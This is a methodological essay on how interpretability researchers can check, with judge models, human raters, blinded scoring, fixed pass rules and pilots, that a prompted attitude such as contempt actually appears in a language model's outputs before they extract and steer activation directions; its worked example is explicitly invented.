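# Checking that a language model shows an elicited attitude before studying its internals

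## What a manipulation check is and why studies of model internals need one

A manipulation check measures whether an experimental treatment produced the state the experimenter intended. The practice comes from psychology, where a researcher who shows people a frightening film in order to study fear may also measure whether the film frightened them. Researchers who study large language models, the programs behind chatbots, need the same precaution. Their treatment is often a prompt that tells the model to take some attitude toward the user, such as contempt. They then look inside the model for whatever represents that attitude. If the prompt did not work, they are studying something other than contempt and mislabeling it.

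"Attitude" here means a stance, visible in what the model writes, toward a person, thing or situation. The term doesn't imply that the model feels anything.

### The usual study

In a hypothetical study with invented figures, a team wants to know how a chat model represents contempt for its user, and chooses respect as the opposite pole. The team writes 100 scenarios, each a short message from a user. In one, the user wants comments on a first short story; in another, the user has broken the same spreadsheet for the third time. The model receives every scenario twice, once with an instruction to treat the user with contempt and once with an instruction to show respect. Each item consists of a scenario, one of the two instructions and the model's response, so the study has 200 items.

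As the model reads or writes each token (a word or a piece of one), it computes a long list of numbers at each of its layers. These are its activations. The team records them at one layer while the model writes, and averages them over the tokens of the response, so that each item yields a single list. Then it averages the lists within each pole and subtracts. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, write the calculation this way:

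$$v_\ell = \frac{1}{|D^+|}\sum_{x \in D^+} h_\ell(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D^-|}\sum_{x \in D^-} h_\ell(x)$$

Here $\ell$ is the layer, $x$ is one response, and $h_\ell(x)$ is the average activation at that layer over the tokens of $x$. $D^+$ is the set of responses meant to show contempt, $D^-$ is the set meant to show respect, and the vertical bars give the number of responses in a set. The result, $v_\ell$, is a vector with as many entries as each activation, and it points from the average "respect" response to the average "contempt" response.

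The team then tests the direction by probing and by steering. Probing measures a property from the activations, here by projecting the activations for new text onto $v_\ell$. A high value should indicate contempt. Geng, Abend and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs*, did this for 385 personality traits, using quoted lines from 256 fictional characters they had excluded from the extraction. The resulting profiles had a median correlation of 0.33 with human ratings of the same characters. To steer, the team adds a multiple of the direction to the activations while the model writes and checks whether the text becomes more contemptuous.

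Published studies follow this basic procedure but differ a good deal in how closely they check the responses before averaging. Geng and colleagues collected 150 responses per pole, had a second language model (a judge) score each one from 0 to 100 between the two poles, and discarded those that scored from 30 to 70. *Persona Matters* (2026) kept a response only if the judge gave it at least 50 out of 100 for both the trait and coherence. *The Assistant Axis* (2026), which covers 240 traits, required a gap of at least 50 points between the scores under opposed prompts. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026) used a lighter check. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 12 stories on each of 100 topics for each of 171 emotions, then checked the emotional content by reading ten stories for each of thirty emotions, or 300 of about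 205,000 stories.

### What goes wrong without a check

Subtracting the mean of one set of responses from the mean of the other cancels what the sets have in common and keeps every average difference between them, wanted or not. According to *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026), the difference of means approximately isolates the target when everything else has similar means in both groups. But according to *AutoLexSteer* (2026), contrasting prompts often also differ in length, syntax, answer format and framing, and the resulting direction may encode those differences too.

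Failed items make this worse. Suppose that in the invented study all 100 respect items come out as planned, while under the contempt instruction the model writes 60 contemptuous responses, 25 ordinary polite ones and 15 refusals to belittle anybody. A team that does not check puts all 100 into $D^+$. Writing $\mu$ for the mean activation of each group, it obtains

$$v = 0.60\,(\mu_{\text{contempt}} - \mu_{\text{respect}}) + 0.25\,(\mu_{\text{polite}} - \mu_{\text{respect}}) + 0.15\,(\mu_{\text{refusal}} - \mu_{\text{respect}})$$

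Even fifteen refusals in a hundred can distort the result, because the weight of each term depends on distance as well as number. If refusals lie five times as far from the respectful responses as the contemptuous ones do, the refusal term has a length of 0.75 and the contempt term 0.60, so the direction the team calls "contempt" reflects refusal more than contempt.

The polite responses cause a different problem. The model writes every token with the instruction in its context, so its activations can reflect the words of the contempt instruction even where the answer shows no contempt. The middle term can therefore be nonzero because of the prompt's wording, even if the polite answers read like the respectful ones.

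Such failures occur in practice. Zeng and colleagues found that the open-weight model gpt-oss-20b would not produce positive examples when its instructions contained the word "evil", which left $D^+$ empty. Geng and colleagues found a partial failure, which is easier to overlook. When their instruction named only the trait, the model gave fewer than ten usable responses out of 150 for the harmful pole on 18 of 54 morally loaded scales. When they told the model to be a particular fictional character known for the trait, none of the 54 scales had this shortfall.

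A manipulation can also fail without obvious signs. *Alignment Backfire* (2026) used a prompt prefix meant to make models speak more protectively. The prefix worked in the pilot, but in the main experiment, with two models and two languages, the ratios measuring its effect on protective vocabulary were 0.74, 1.00, 0.99 and 1.17, where 1 means no change. A researcher who had studied the activations without first checking the outputs would have found a difference between the conditions, with no warning that the prefix had not reliably made the models speak more protectively.

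Probing probably would not have given the warning. Fan (2026), in *Can Activation Steering Substitute for Prompt-Based Affective Priming in LLM Digital Twins?*, computed a direction from the difference between texts in which people recalled feeling grateful and texts in which people described their morning routine. A probe distinguished the two kinds of text with perfect accuracy on held-out examples at all 14 layers tested. But Fan states that the direction mixes emotional content with topic and with the wording of the instruction. The mixture was deliberate, because the aim was to replace the whole writing task, including its wording. A probe can separate the two kinds of text by topic alone, and in the invented study it could score just as well by detecting which instruction the model had been given.

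Steering is a harder test to pass by accident, but adding a direction that is only partly contempt will still produce some contempt, so success shows only that contempt is part of the direction. The closest documented case of a misnamed direction comes from a reasoning task in which a model had to label statements as entailment or contradiction. According to *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026), when a model's failures fall mainly on one label, a direction built by contrasting successes with failures will capture a preference for a label, whether or not it also captures reasoning. Refusals under a contempt prompt are similarly lopsided, since almost all of them fall at one pole.

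### Four claims that are easy to confuse

A sentence such as "we elicited contempt and located its direction" can run together four claims, each of which needs its own evidence.

We can confirm that the prompt asked for contempt by reading it, but we can't tell from the prompt how the model responded, as gpt-oss-20b's refusals show.

*The response expresses contempt* is a claim about a piece of text. A human rater or a judge model can assess it without knowing which instruction produced the text. Of the four claims, only this one is directly supported by a check on responses.

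A check on responses gives only indirect support for the claim that a model's activations represent contempt. It establishes which items deserve the label before anyone averages their activations, but the main evidence has to come from probing, steering and controls for wording. A model that reads an instruction to be contemptuous and then answers politely may well still represent contempt somewhere, if only because the word is in its context. An item that fails the check is therefore poor material for finding a direction for contempt, but the failure does not prove that the activations lack the concept.

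A check on responses gives no evidence that the model holds contempt, in the ordinary sense of having the attitude as its own and keeping it once the instruction is gone. When Geng and colleagues told Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct that it was Petyr Baelish from *Game of Thrones*, known for being cunning, a cunning answer showed only that the model could write the part. Finding a well-validated direction in the model's activations would not show that it holds the attitude either. The emotion representations that Sofroniew and colleagues found in Claude follow whichever emotion matters at the current point in the text. They do not by themselves track the emotional state of any one character, including the assistant, and the researchers stress that the representations do not imply subjective experience.

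Lin (2025), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, warns that a manipulation can change a model's behaviour without producing the psychological process the theory is about. For example, a researcher might try to create social pressure with a prompt like "Everyone agrees with X." The model's answers may shift because its training text associates such phrases with agreement, without anything resembling a fear of exclusion. Lin calls a statistical regularity that researchers mistake for a psychological phenomenon a "measurement phantom". Defining attitude as something that shows in the writing avoids part of this problem, but it supports only a more modest conclusion.

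### Where the practice comes from

In *Are Manipulation Checks Necessary?*, Hauser, Ellsworth and Gonzalez (2018) trace the idea of a manipulation check to one of the first articles on laboratory experiments as a research method. Its author, the social psychologist Leon Festinger, warned that it is "rarely safe to assume beforehand" that a manipulation will succeed and will match the concept the experimenter has in mind. For example, a film chosen to make people sad may leave them unmoved, or it may make them sad and also hostile toward the experimenter.

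Stanley Schachter's experiments on anxiety, published in 1959, show how a manipulation check works and how it can tempt researchers to regroup participants by their results. Schachter wanted to know whether anxious people seek company. An experimenter told participants that they would receive a series of electric shocks. They then filled in an anxiety scale, which was the check, and afterwards said whether they would rather wait alone or with others. The threat raised anxiety in the first experiment but not reliably in the follow-ups. In some of those, Schachter regrouped the participants by the anxiety they had reported, and a relationship that had not been statistically significant became significant. But the new groups were not randomly assigned, so the comparison showed only a correlation. Researchers who drop items that fail the check from a language-model study run a similar risk.

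By the 2010s, manipulation checks were common but not universal. Hauser and colleagues reviewed 614 empirical papers published in five psychology journals between January 2015 and February 2016, and found at least one check in 204 of them (33%). The share ranged from 15% in *Psychological Science* to 63% in the attitudes section of the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology*. Of the 204 papers, 180 (88%) used a verbal check that always came at the same point in the procedure. Asking people about their feelings can change those feelings, and a researcher who never varies when the question is asked cannot tell whether it did.

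### Whether checks are needed at all

In *On the Limitations of Manipulation Checks*, Fayant, Sigall and colleagues (2017) build on a 1998 argument by Sigall and Mills and think that manipulation checks are overrated. If an experimental result has no rival explanation, passing or failing the check does not change how well the result is supported. If there are rival explanations, a passed check does not exclude them, because the treatment may have changed several states when the check measured only one. A failed check is also inconclusive, since the measure may have been poor. They conclude that, outside special cases such as pilot testing, checks provide no useful information about whether a treatment captured the intended concept, and that they do harm by making researchers overconfident.

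The evidence for this overconfidence is weak. Fayant and colleagues surveyed 101 researchers at a conference in 2016, and about 78% said a check was necessary in a well-designed laboratory experiment. But researchers who read a study summary with a passed check were only slightly more certain of its conclusion than those who read it without one (5.1 against 4.5 on a ten-point scale), and the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.15). Of those whose summary had no check, 71% said that adding one would allow the conclusion, but only 40% of those whose summary included a check said that it did.

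Fiedler et al. (2021) defend manipulation checks in *Quo Vadis, Methodology?*, responding in particular to Hauser and colleagues. They argue that a hypothesis of the form "a change in x causes a change in y" presupposes that x changed, and that without this premise there is no reason to predict anything about y. They want a "diagnostic" check, which confirms the intended change and rules out the likely unintended ones. Only about 5% of the 175 studies they coded from one leading journal attempted this. They concede that an experiment does not need its own check if a pilot or earlier work has established the treatment. Sceptics still disagree, and *Making inferential leaps* (2022) describes checks as "at best uninformative". However, the first substitute it proposes is assessing how specific a manipulation is, which is close to what Fiedler et al. mean by diagnostic.

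The case for checking is stronger in studies of model internals than in psychology, partly because a judge can read finished responses without disturbing the model that wrote them. A check risks altering the model's state only when researchers question the model itself. The findings also depend more on the check. In a psychology experiment with random assignment, the treatment's effect on behaviour remains a finding whatever the check shows. In the invented study, the outcome is a direction that gets its name from the prompts. If the contempt prompt failed, the study would show only the unsurprising result that two different prompts led to different activations.

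The odds formula that Fiedler et al. use to describe scientific inference makes the point more exactly:

$$\frac{P(H \mid D)}{P(R \mid D)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(R)} \times \frac{P(D \mid H)}{P(D \mid R)}$$

Let $H$ be the hypothesis that the direction encodes contempt, $R$ the rival hypothesis that it encodes the wording of the instruction, and $D$ the result that a probe separates the two poles perfectly. $D$ is almost certain under both hypotheses, so the ratio $P(D \mid H)/P(D \mid R)$ is close to 1, and the perfect probe barely changes the odds of $H$ against $R$.

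A passed check on responses would not rule out the contempt wording as an explanation, because the model wrote its contemptuous responses under that wording too. To that extent, the objection of Fayant and colleagues also applies to language models. The check does address the other two rival explanations, refusal and the neutral answer, which account for 40 of the 100 contempt items in the invented study.

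A pilot may not be enough here, although both camps in psychology accept pilot testing. The prefix in *Alignment Backfire* passed its pilot and then failed in every cell of the main experiment. Once a judge model is set up, scoring the responses that go into the average takes little more work than scoring a sample beforehand.

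## Writing the scenarios and fixing the pass rule in advance

The team in the invented study can prevent some of the failures before it scores anything. A model that is simply told to be contemptuous may refuse, and a model given a scenario that leaves no room for contempt may respond with ordinary politeness. So before it sees any results, the team has to choose how to elicit the attitude, screen its scenarios, and decide what counts as success.

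### Four ways to elicit an attitude

The simplest way to elicit an attitude is a direct instruction, such as "Treat the user with contempt." Researchers usually write several versions so that the average doesn't depend on one phrasing. *Persona Matters* used five versions for each pole with 20 questions. *The Assistant Axis* paired five system prompts (instructions that come before the conversation) with 240 questions for each of 275 roles, giving 1,200 responses per role. But adding versions doesn't remove what they all share. Every contempt instruction contains the word "contempt" or a close relative and asks for behavior that a chat model's training discourages. Keeman (2026), in *Whether, Not Which*, raises a similar problem in emotion research, arguing that every study that reported "emotion circuits" used text with explicit emotion words, so the circuits may detect a word like "devastated"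 rather than its meaning.

The team can ask for the attitude less directly by telling the model that it is a named character, such as Severus Snape from *Harry Potter*. A model that declines to belittle a user may still agree to play Snape, but it will probably also pick up his sarcasm, his job as a schoolteacher and the vocabulary of magic. A character who isn't from a known book or film avoids some of this. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) studied base models, which only continue text, by giving them a description of a man called Alex and a sentence beginning "If Alex...". However, the evil Alex, who treats every action as a move on a chessboard, brings a melodramatic prose style, and his attitude is that of a character in a story, which differs from a chatbot's stance toward its user.

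A situation can invite an attitude without an instruction or an assigned role. Sofroniew and colleagues wrote 12 short user messages that do this, including one from a user whose coworker had won a promotion for the user's own project. However, the topic of these messages changes from one emotion to the next, and the model may not react as a person would. All 12 messages, even those about anger and fear, activated the direction for "loving", which fits the assistant's tendency to answer with empathy. A team that used messages from exasperating users to elicit contempt would probably get patient replies instead. To keep the topic constant, Sofroniew and colleagues also used templates in which only a number changed, such as the dose of Tylenol a user reports having taken. In the invented study, a template could vary how many times the user has broken the same spreadsheet, such as twice or twenty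 times.

Researchers can try to elicit an attitude with a scene that the model imagines and describes in its own words. Ho, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Induced Emotion Bias LLM Behaviors in Sequential Decision Making?*, asked models to describe, in about 100 words, a scenario that would give them a strong emotion, without naming the emotion. They then inserted the scene into a conversation as the model's answer to "How are you feeling right now?" One scene for anger describes a friend who loses a job to someone undeserving. It never mentions anger, but it mentions frustration, and the friend collapses in tears, a detail that would fit sadness just as well.

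A story that doesn't name an emotion can still contain words associated with it. Sofroniew and colleagues had also forbidden the model that wrote their stories to use the emotion word or its synonyms. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) tested this ban on a separate set of stories written under the same prompt. It reduced each story to the average of its words' static vectors, which are fixed lists of numbers that ignore context and word order. On new topics, these averages ranked a story about a given emotion above a story about another emotion 84 to 88% of the time. In one of the original stories, a man faces arrest, has no job and has lost his wife, and many of those words often occur near "desperate" in ordinary text. A probe that succeeds on scenes that don't name the emotion may therefore still be detecting vocabulary. The number templates are better evidence because their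 wording hardly changes.

Each of these methods adds something besides the attitude. The team should use two if it can, because a direction that appears both under an instruction and under a scene that doesn't name the attitude is less likely to come from the wording of either.

### Screening the scenarios

Geng and colleagues screened their scenarios before they generated a single response. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, wrote ten scenarios for each trait scale, and a second model, GPT-4.1-mini, judged each one against a rubric with three requirements:

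- The scenario must separate the poles. People at opposite ends of the scale would act differently in it, mainly because of that trait.
- It must not name either pole.
- It must not make one answer the easier one. The instructions to Gemini ruled out scenarios in which one response is more ethical, looks more competent or fits an obvious social role.

When a scenario failed, Gemini wrote a replacement at a higher temperature, which makes output more varied. After three unsuccessful rounds, the researchers dropped the scenario. A scale needed ten valid scenarios to stay in the study, and 402 of 414 scales had them.

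In the invented study, a question about the boiling point of water would not separate the poles, because a contemptuous model and a respectful one could both answer "100 °C". A message that says "please don't treat me with contempt" names a pole. The request for comments on a first short story avoids both problems, since the model could respond with either a sneer or a careful reading. The broken spreadsheet is a doubtful case, because a third breakage might make the model impatient regardless of the instruction.

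No scenario can fully meet the last requirement when the attitude is contempt, because respect is nearly always the more ethical response and chat models learn to give it. Geng and colleagues had the same difficulty with 54 scales, where screening flagged an ethical problem with one pole. They kept those scales, which seems right, since they could have learned little about harmful traits without them. But this meant that screening alone could not ensure usable responses at both poles.

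### What a character's name contributes

Geng and colleagues compared their trait-only and character-and-trait instructions with character-only instructions on all 402 scales. They counted a scale as usable if at least ten responses at each pole scored firmly on the intended side.

| Instruction | Usable scales, of 402 | Harmful pole below ten responses, of 54 | Agreement with human trait structure, 220 scales |
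|---|---|---|---|
| Trait only | 255 (63%) | 18 | 0.635 |
| Character only | 310 (77%) | 5 | 0.707 |
| Character and trait | 385 (96%) | 0 | 0.775 |

The researchers attribute the weak harmful poles to safety training, which makes the model decline to act out a harmful trait even when instructed to. But a suppressed harmful pole accounts for at most 18 of the 147 scales lost with the trait-only instruction. On most of the others, a bare trait word was perhaps too weak a cue to produce strong responses at both ends.

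The last column gives the correlation between two tables. One shows how strongly each pair of traits correlates in people's ratings of fictional characters, and the other shows how similar the model's directions for the same two traits are. Every figure in the column uses the same 220 scales, those for which all three instructions gave a valid direction, so the improvement can't come from a change in which scales the researchers included.

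Names could have raised the agreement by producing clearer examples. Scales with a wider gap between the judge's scores at the two poles did agree somewhat better with the human structure (r = 0.31). But the names may also have built the human structure into the directions. For each scale, Geng and colleagues chose the five highest-rated and five lowest-rated characters, using the same ratings from which they built the human table. If people tend to see cunning characters as cold, a "cunning" direction built from those characters will contain some coldness, and the two traits will look related inside the model partly for that reason.

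The trait-only figure of 0.635 shows that much of the agreement does not depend on names. The researchers also built directions from different pairs of characters, and those for the same trait resembled each other (median r = 0.595, compared with 0.003 for different traits), so one character's quirks probably do not dominate a direction. This result is weaker evidence against imported structure, because all five cunning characters could also be cold. A better test would pair characters who differ in cunning but match in warmth.

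In the invented study, a character such as Snape is worth trying if the plain instruction produces too few contemptuous responses. The respect pole then needs a character too, ideally another teacher from the same school, so that subtracting one pole from the other removes the effect of the shared setting.

### A pass rule with two levels

A pass rule has to settle what counts as success for a single response and how many successes each pole needs.

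Suppose a judge scores the responses in the invented study from 0 (respectful) to 100 (contemptuous), with 50 as neutral. Published cutoffs do not all suit such a scale. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) discarded refusals, then kept responses to the positive instruction that scored 50 or more and responses to the negative instruction that scored 50 or less. Its judge was told to give at least 50 once the trait was somewhat present, so the cutoff separated presence from absence. On a scale between two opposites, the same cutoff would count a neutral answer that scored 45 as respectful. Geng and colleagues used cutoffs of 30 and 70, which would exclude that answer. For its roles, *The Assistant Axis* instead had a judge label each response as full, partial or no role-play, and computed separate vectors from the full and the partial responses.

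The minimum for each pole matters as much as the cutoff. Ten responses out of 150 is a low bar, and in the design of Geng and colleagues each scenario produced 15 responses per pole (five characters, three attempts each). Ten passes could therefore all come from one scenario, and the direction would carry that scenario's content. It is safer to count scenarios. The invented study has one response per scenario at each pole, so its rule could be

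$$\left|\{i : s_i^{+} \ge 70\}\right| \ge 80 \quad \text{and} \quad \left|\{i : s_i^{-} \le 30\}\right| \ge 80$$

where $s_i^{+}$ is the score of the response to scenario $i$ under the contempt instruction and $s_i^{-}$ its score under the respect instruction. With only 60 contemptuous responses, the contempt pole fails, and the team learns this before it looks at any activations. Someone could reasonably defend a minimum lower than 80, but they would have to do so before seeing the 60.

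A high pass count doesn't show that the instruction made a difference, because models express some traits strongly without one. Zeng and colleagues called a trait "natural" if it scored at least 70 out of 100 with no intervention and steering raised the score by no more than 10. All nine of their agentic traits, such as resourcefulness and goal orientation, met this standard in both models they tested, and so did a clinician's empathy. Respect for the user may well be natural too.

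The team therefore needs to run the 100 scenarios a third time, with no instruction about attitude, as a neutral control. *The Assistant Axis* included such a control, collecting 1,200 responses to its usual questions, some with no system prompt and the rest with prompts such as "Respond as yourself". Suppose the neutral responses in the invented study average 20 and the respect responses average 15. Nearly every respect item could pass even though the instruction moved the average by only five points. The resulting direction would run from the model's ordinary manner to contempt, and the team should describe it that way. To claim a separate respect pole, the team could require in advance that each instruction move the average some minimum amount from neutral.

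All these numbers are partly arbitrary, so Zeng and colleagues also derived their labels with cutoffs of 65 and 75 instead of 70. A team can specify such alternatives in advance, along with the main cutoff, and report the results for all of them.

### Strength, distinguishability and concentration

Pass counts on a single scale cannot show whether the model expressed the intended attitude or a close neighbour, such as anger in place of contempt. Ho and colleagues used three criteria that help with this. In their study, a language model rated each imagined scene for valence, from −1 (very unpleasant) to +1 (very pleasant), and for arousal, from 0 (calm) to 1 (highly activated). Each scene is then a point on a plane, and each emotion is a cloud of points. With $p_i$ for the points of one emotion, $\bar p$ for their centre, $q_j$ for the points of another emotion and $C = (0, 0.5)$ for a neutral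 state, the measures are

$$\text{strength} = \lVert \bar p - C \rVert, \qquad \text{distinguishability} = \min_{i,j} \lVert p_i - q_j \rVert, \qquad \text{spread} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lVert p_i - \bar p \rVert$$

A small spread means high concentration, which the researchers take as a sign of a stable emotional state.

The researchers tested four emotions in six models, with 40 runs for each emotion. Happiness was the strongest on average (0.849) but had the largest spread (0.210). Anger was nearly as strong (0.761) and had the smallest spread (0.132). Anxiety was close to anger on both measures, and sadness was the weakest (0.516). Anger and sadness were 0.30 apart in Qwen3-4B but zero apart in Gemma3-4B and Phi-4-Mini. The researchers left those two models out of the main experiment and made anger their primary emotion.

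In a simpler check, language models had to assign each scene to one of the four emotions. They chose the intended one 96% of the time, and three human annotators averaged 95% on a sample of 80 scenes. This check ranked the models quite differently. Gemma3-4B, which the researchers excluded, had no mismatches, while gpt-oss-20b, which they kept, had the highest mismatch rate, at 7.5%.

The distance measure probably causes much of this disagreement. It depends on the single closest pair among 1,600 (40 angry scenes times 40 sad ones), so one stray rating can bring it to zero. It also depends on the scale. When Ho and colleagues recomputed it with both ratings running from 0 to 1, Llama-3.1-8B, which they kept, scored 0.05, the same as Gemma3-4B. Distinguishability is a sound criterion, but the share of responses that a judge assigns to the wrong attitude would measure it more reliably. Ho and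 colleagues also report no cutoff fixed before the test, so it is hard to say whether a model with a distance of 0.10 passed.

Their check also has a limit that applies to any imagined scene. It measured the scene, while the main experiment measured what the model did afterwards in a gambling task of up to 100 rounds, where induced emotion made no significant difference on average. Given the check, the scenes probably expressed anger, but that anger may not have influenced the model once the game began. Bukowski, Potoczek and colleagues (2024), in *What do we manipulate when reminding people of (not) having control?*, describe the same problem in experiments on people. Participants recall a time when they had or lacked control, and a check may confirm only that they recalled a suitable event, not that their present sense of control changed. If the invented study used imagined scenes, the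 judge would have to score the model's replies to the users as well as the scenes.

### Piloting on separate scenarios

Social psychologists have often skipped this kind of preparation. In *Construct Validation of Experimental Manipulations in Social Psychology* (2021), Chester and Lasko coded 348 manipulations from the 2017 issues of one leading journal. Researchers had created the vast majority for the study at hand without validating them first. Roughly two fifths rested on face validity alone, meaning they looked as if they should work. VCU News' *An untested foundation?* gives 42%, while Bukowski and colleagues cite the same review for 48%. Chester told VCU News that the validity of these manipulations is unknown, which does not mean they are invalid.

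A pilot lets researchers find problems while they can still change the study. In *What Pilot Studies Can (and Cannot) Do for Validity in Psychological Research*, Seetahul, Elsherif and colleagues recommend using one to set exclusion thresholds before the main study. In the invented study, the team could screen 120 scenarios and set aside 20 for the pilot. It could use those 20 to reword the instructions, try a character and see where the judge's scores fall. It would then write down the final instructions and the pass rule, and run the other 100 scenarios without changing either.

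The pilot needs its own scenarios because the prompt that scores best out of several usually looks better than it is. Suppose five wordings of the contempt instruction would each succeed on 60% of all possible scenarios. On a sample of 20, the observed rate typically varies by about 11 percentage points (one standard deviation), so the best of the five will show a little over 70% on average. The team would pick that wording and believe it had improved something, but the rate would fall back to about 60% on the 100 fresh scenarios. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* used a similar separation at a later stage, extracting each direction with 20 questions and evaluating it with a different 20.

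Adjusting the rule after the main run is riskier still, because by then the team may know how each cutoff affects the direction. If a cutoff of 50 gives a direction that steers better than a cutoff of 70, the team may decide that 50 was the sensible choice all along, and the check would no longer be independent of the finding it is meant to support. Seetahul and colleagues describe a counterpart in psychology called "pilot-hacking", in which researchers try analyses on early data until one gives a significant result, then collect more data and apply the same analysis to all of it. Simulations they cite suggest this is far more effective at producing significant results than merely abandoning unpromising pilots.

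Pilots can mislead in other ways. Seetahul and colleagues warn against "stimulus hacking", in which researchers test a large pool of materials, keep those with large effects and do not report the selection. A team that wrote 500 scenarios and kept the 100 with the most contemptuous responses would be doing this. Screening by rubric avoids the problem because the judge sees only the scenario, before any response exists. Researchers can also strengthen a manipulation so much that it captures only part of the concept. If the team strengthens its instruction until every response scores above 95, it may get crude insults and lose the cool dismissiveness that is often part of contempt.

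Twenty scenarios are enough for a pilot meant to catch large failures. A pilot of that size will usually show that an instruction works only 30% of the time when the rule requires 80%, but it cannot distinguish 75% from 85%. An instruction that does well in the pilot can therefore still fall below the minimum in the main run. If that happens, the team should report the failure and test any new wording on scenarios it has not used before.

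## Scoring the expressed attitude with judges and human raters

After running its 100 scenarios, the team in the invented study must score every response before it can apply the pass rule. People could read 200 responses in a day or two, but published studies often have tens of thousands, so researchers usually have a judge model score the responses and people check a sample. The judge makes mistakes, and some of them affect the direction.

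### What the judge reads and what it returns

Geng and colleagues use GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. It reads the scenario, the response and the words for the two poles, and must reply with only a number from 0 to 100.

The researchers do not use the number the judge would write. They look up the probability $p(k)$ that it assigns to each whole number $k$ from 0 to 100, and take the expected value:

$$s = \sum_{k=0}^{100} k\,p(k)$$

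Suppose the judge gives a response a 40% chance of scoring 65, a 35% chance of 80 and a 25% chance of 85. The most likely score is 65, which fails a cutoff of 70. The expected value is about 75, which passes. Passing seems the better result, since the judge puts 60% of its probability above the cutoff. *TrustJudge* (2025) notes that taking only the most likely score gives the same result for quite different distributions. According to *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025), judges that reason before scoring often concentrate their probability so heavily on one score that the two methods give nearly the same result. Leaving out the reasoning often improved the scores, especially when researchers used the expected value.

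If a provider does not reveal these probabilities, the team can ask the judge several times and average the answers. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, compared the two methods on questionnaire answers from seven models and found that averages over 30 runs correlated with the expected values at 0.999. A single answer is less reliable. Popov (2026), in *Same Text, Different Filename*, had three current models grade the same documents thousands of times from 0 to 10. Claude Sonnet 5.5 used three values for 76% of its grades, and its repeated grades for an unchanged document commonly varied by half a point either way. That equals five points on a 100-point scale, which is enough to move a borderline response across a cutoff.

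The expected value also doesn't show whether a judge is split between very different scores. A judge that puts half its probability on 10 and half on 90 gives a response 50, the same score as a judge that puts all its probability on 50. Sarcastic praise could easily cause such a split. The team should record the spread along with the score and have a person read the responses where the spread is wide.

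A checklist can make the score easier to interpret. In *The Effect of Emotional Context on Large Language Models' Endorsement*, Shin, Han and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly models encouraged users to go through with rash decisions, such as quitting a job to write full time. Their judge rated eight features from 0 to 4, including praise, optimism and warnings about money (reverse-scored), and the researchers rescaled the total to 0–100. A checklist for contempt might include mockery and dismissal, with courtesy and attention to the user's question reverse-scored. The team could then see whether a score of 75 came from insults or from indifference, but they would be committed to one account of what contempt consists of.

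### Hiding the instruction from the judge

The judge should not see the instruction that produced the response. A judge that reads "Treat the user with contempt" before a curt but civil answer may well rate the answer as contemptuous because of the instruction. The score would then partly reflect the instruction itself, when it is supposed to measure the instruction's effect on the response.

Clinical trials often keep the clinicians who assess patients from knowing who received which treatment, because that knowledge can bias their assessments. Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026) draw a comparison with this practice in *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* and test for the same problem with language models. In their experiment, a model answered a question, read what six other people supposedly thought, and answered again. Six judges then rated the final answer twice, once seeing only the question and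 answer and once seeing the six opinions as well. Seeing the opinions changed the ratings. The opinions seemed to affect the answer more with some judges, and less with others, than they did under blind rating.

Much smaller cues can change a score. Popov varied only the filename shown with a document, for example from "Document" to "Document_from_Claude". Across 10,944 grades, the average effects were mostly 0.1 to 0.2 points out of 10, but Claude Sonnet 5.5's grades for one document differed by 0.85 between two filenames. Filenames that named a language model lowered the grades from the OpenAI and Google judges and raised those from the Anthropic one. Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, likewise found that models agreed closely about a text when they were given no author, but agreed less when they were told who had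 supposedly written it.

An eliciting prompt is a stronger cue than a filename because it implies what the score should be. The closest documented case is in *Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind* (2026), where a judge graded models' descriptions of short animated clips. The judge's prompt had included the average grade that people received for each clip. An audit concluded that this raised the grades and made the later comparison with people partly circular.

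None of these experiments showed a judge an instruction to be contemptuous, so we don't know how large the bias would be in the invented study. But hiding the instruction is easy. *The Severance Problem* (2026) hid the system prompt from its judge to avoid this kind of bias, while still supplying the scenario and the facts about the user that the judge needed. Judges do need some context. In the experiment by Guerra and colleagues, judges gave high ratings to 73.3% of answers known to be correct when they had no answer key, and to 97.5% when they had one. For contempt, the scenario and a definition of each pole should be enough. If a response looks contemptuous only to someone who has read the instruction, it does not show the attitude in the sense used here.

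Blinding can also fail when the response itself reveals the instruction. A response may repeat it ("since you want contempt..."), or a model playing Snape may mention Hogwarts. The team can search for such phrases and mark the responses that contain them. It should also score each response in a separate conversation, in random order, and put contempt at 100 for half of the calls and at 0 for the other half. Any sample verdicts in the judge's prompt need to be balanced. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) found that when a judge scored answers about videos, a surplus of favourable examples made it more lenient, but an equal surplus of unfavourable ones did not make it stricter.

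### Comparing the judge with people

Geng and colleagues tested their judge on 100 responses from ten randomly chosen trait scales. Four colleagues and acquaintances read each response with its scenario and the two pole words, then chose one of the poles or "hard to tell". They did not know the pole specified in the prompt or the judge's score. Pairs of raters agreed on 76% of responses, and the judge agreed with the raters on 73%.

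The judge therefore did about as well as another person would have, but the raters agreed only moderately with each other. Raters choosing at random among the three options, in roughly the proportions these raters used, would agree on a little over a third of responses, so 76% agreement is about 60% of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

For a pass rule, it matters more which errors the judge makes. The researchers took the raters' most common answer as the truth and asked whether the filter, with its cutoffs of 30 and 70, kept the right responses. It kept 82% of those that people thought expressed the prompted pole (its recall) and 37% of those that people thought did not (its false-positive rate). The following counts match the published rates to within about one percentage point:

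| | Filter kept it | Filter dropped it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People saw the prompted pole | 51 | 11 | 62 |
| People did not | 14 | 24 | 38 |
| Total | 65 | 35 | 100 |

Of the responses the filter kept, 79% matched the prompted pole, 15% were ambiguous and 6% showed the opposite pole. So most of the false positives were unclear texts that the judge had scored as clear. The researchers oversampled responses that the judge had placed at the wrong pole, because these were rare and the sample needed at least one per scale. This probably makes the measured recall and false-positive rate slightly lower than the true values.

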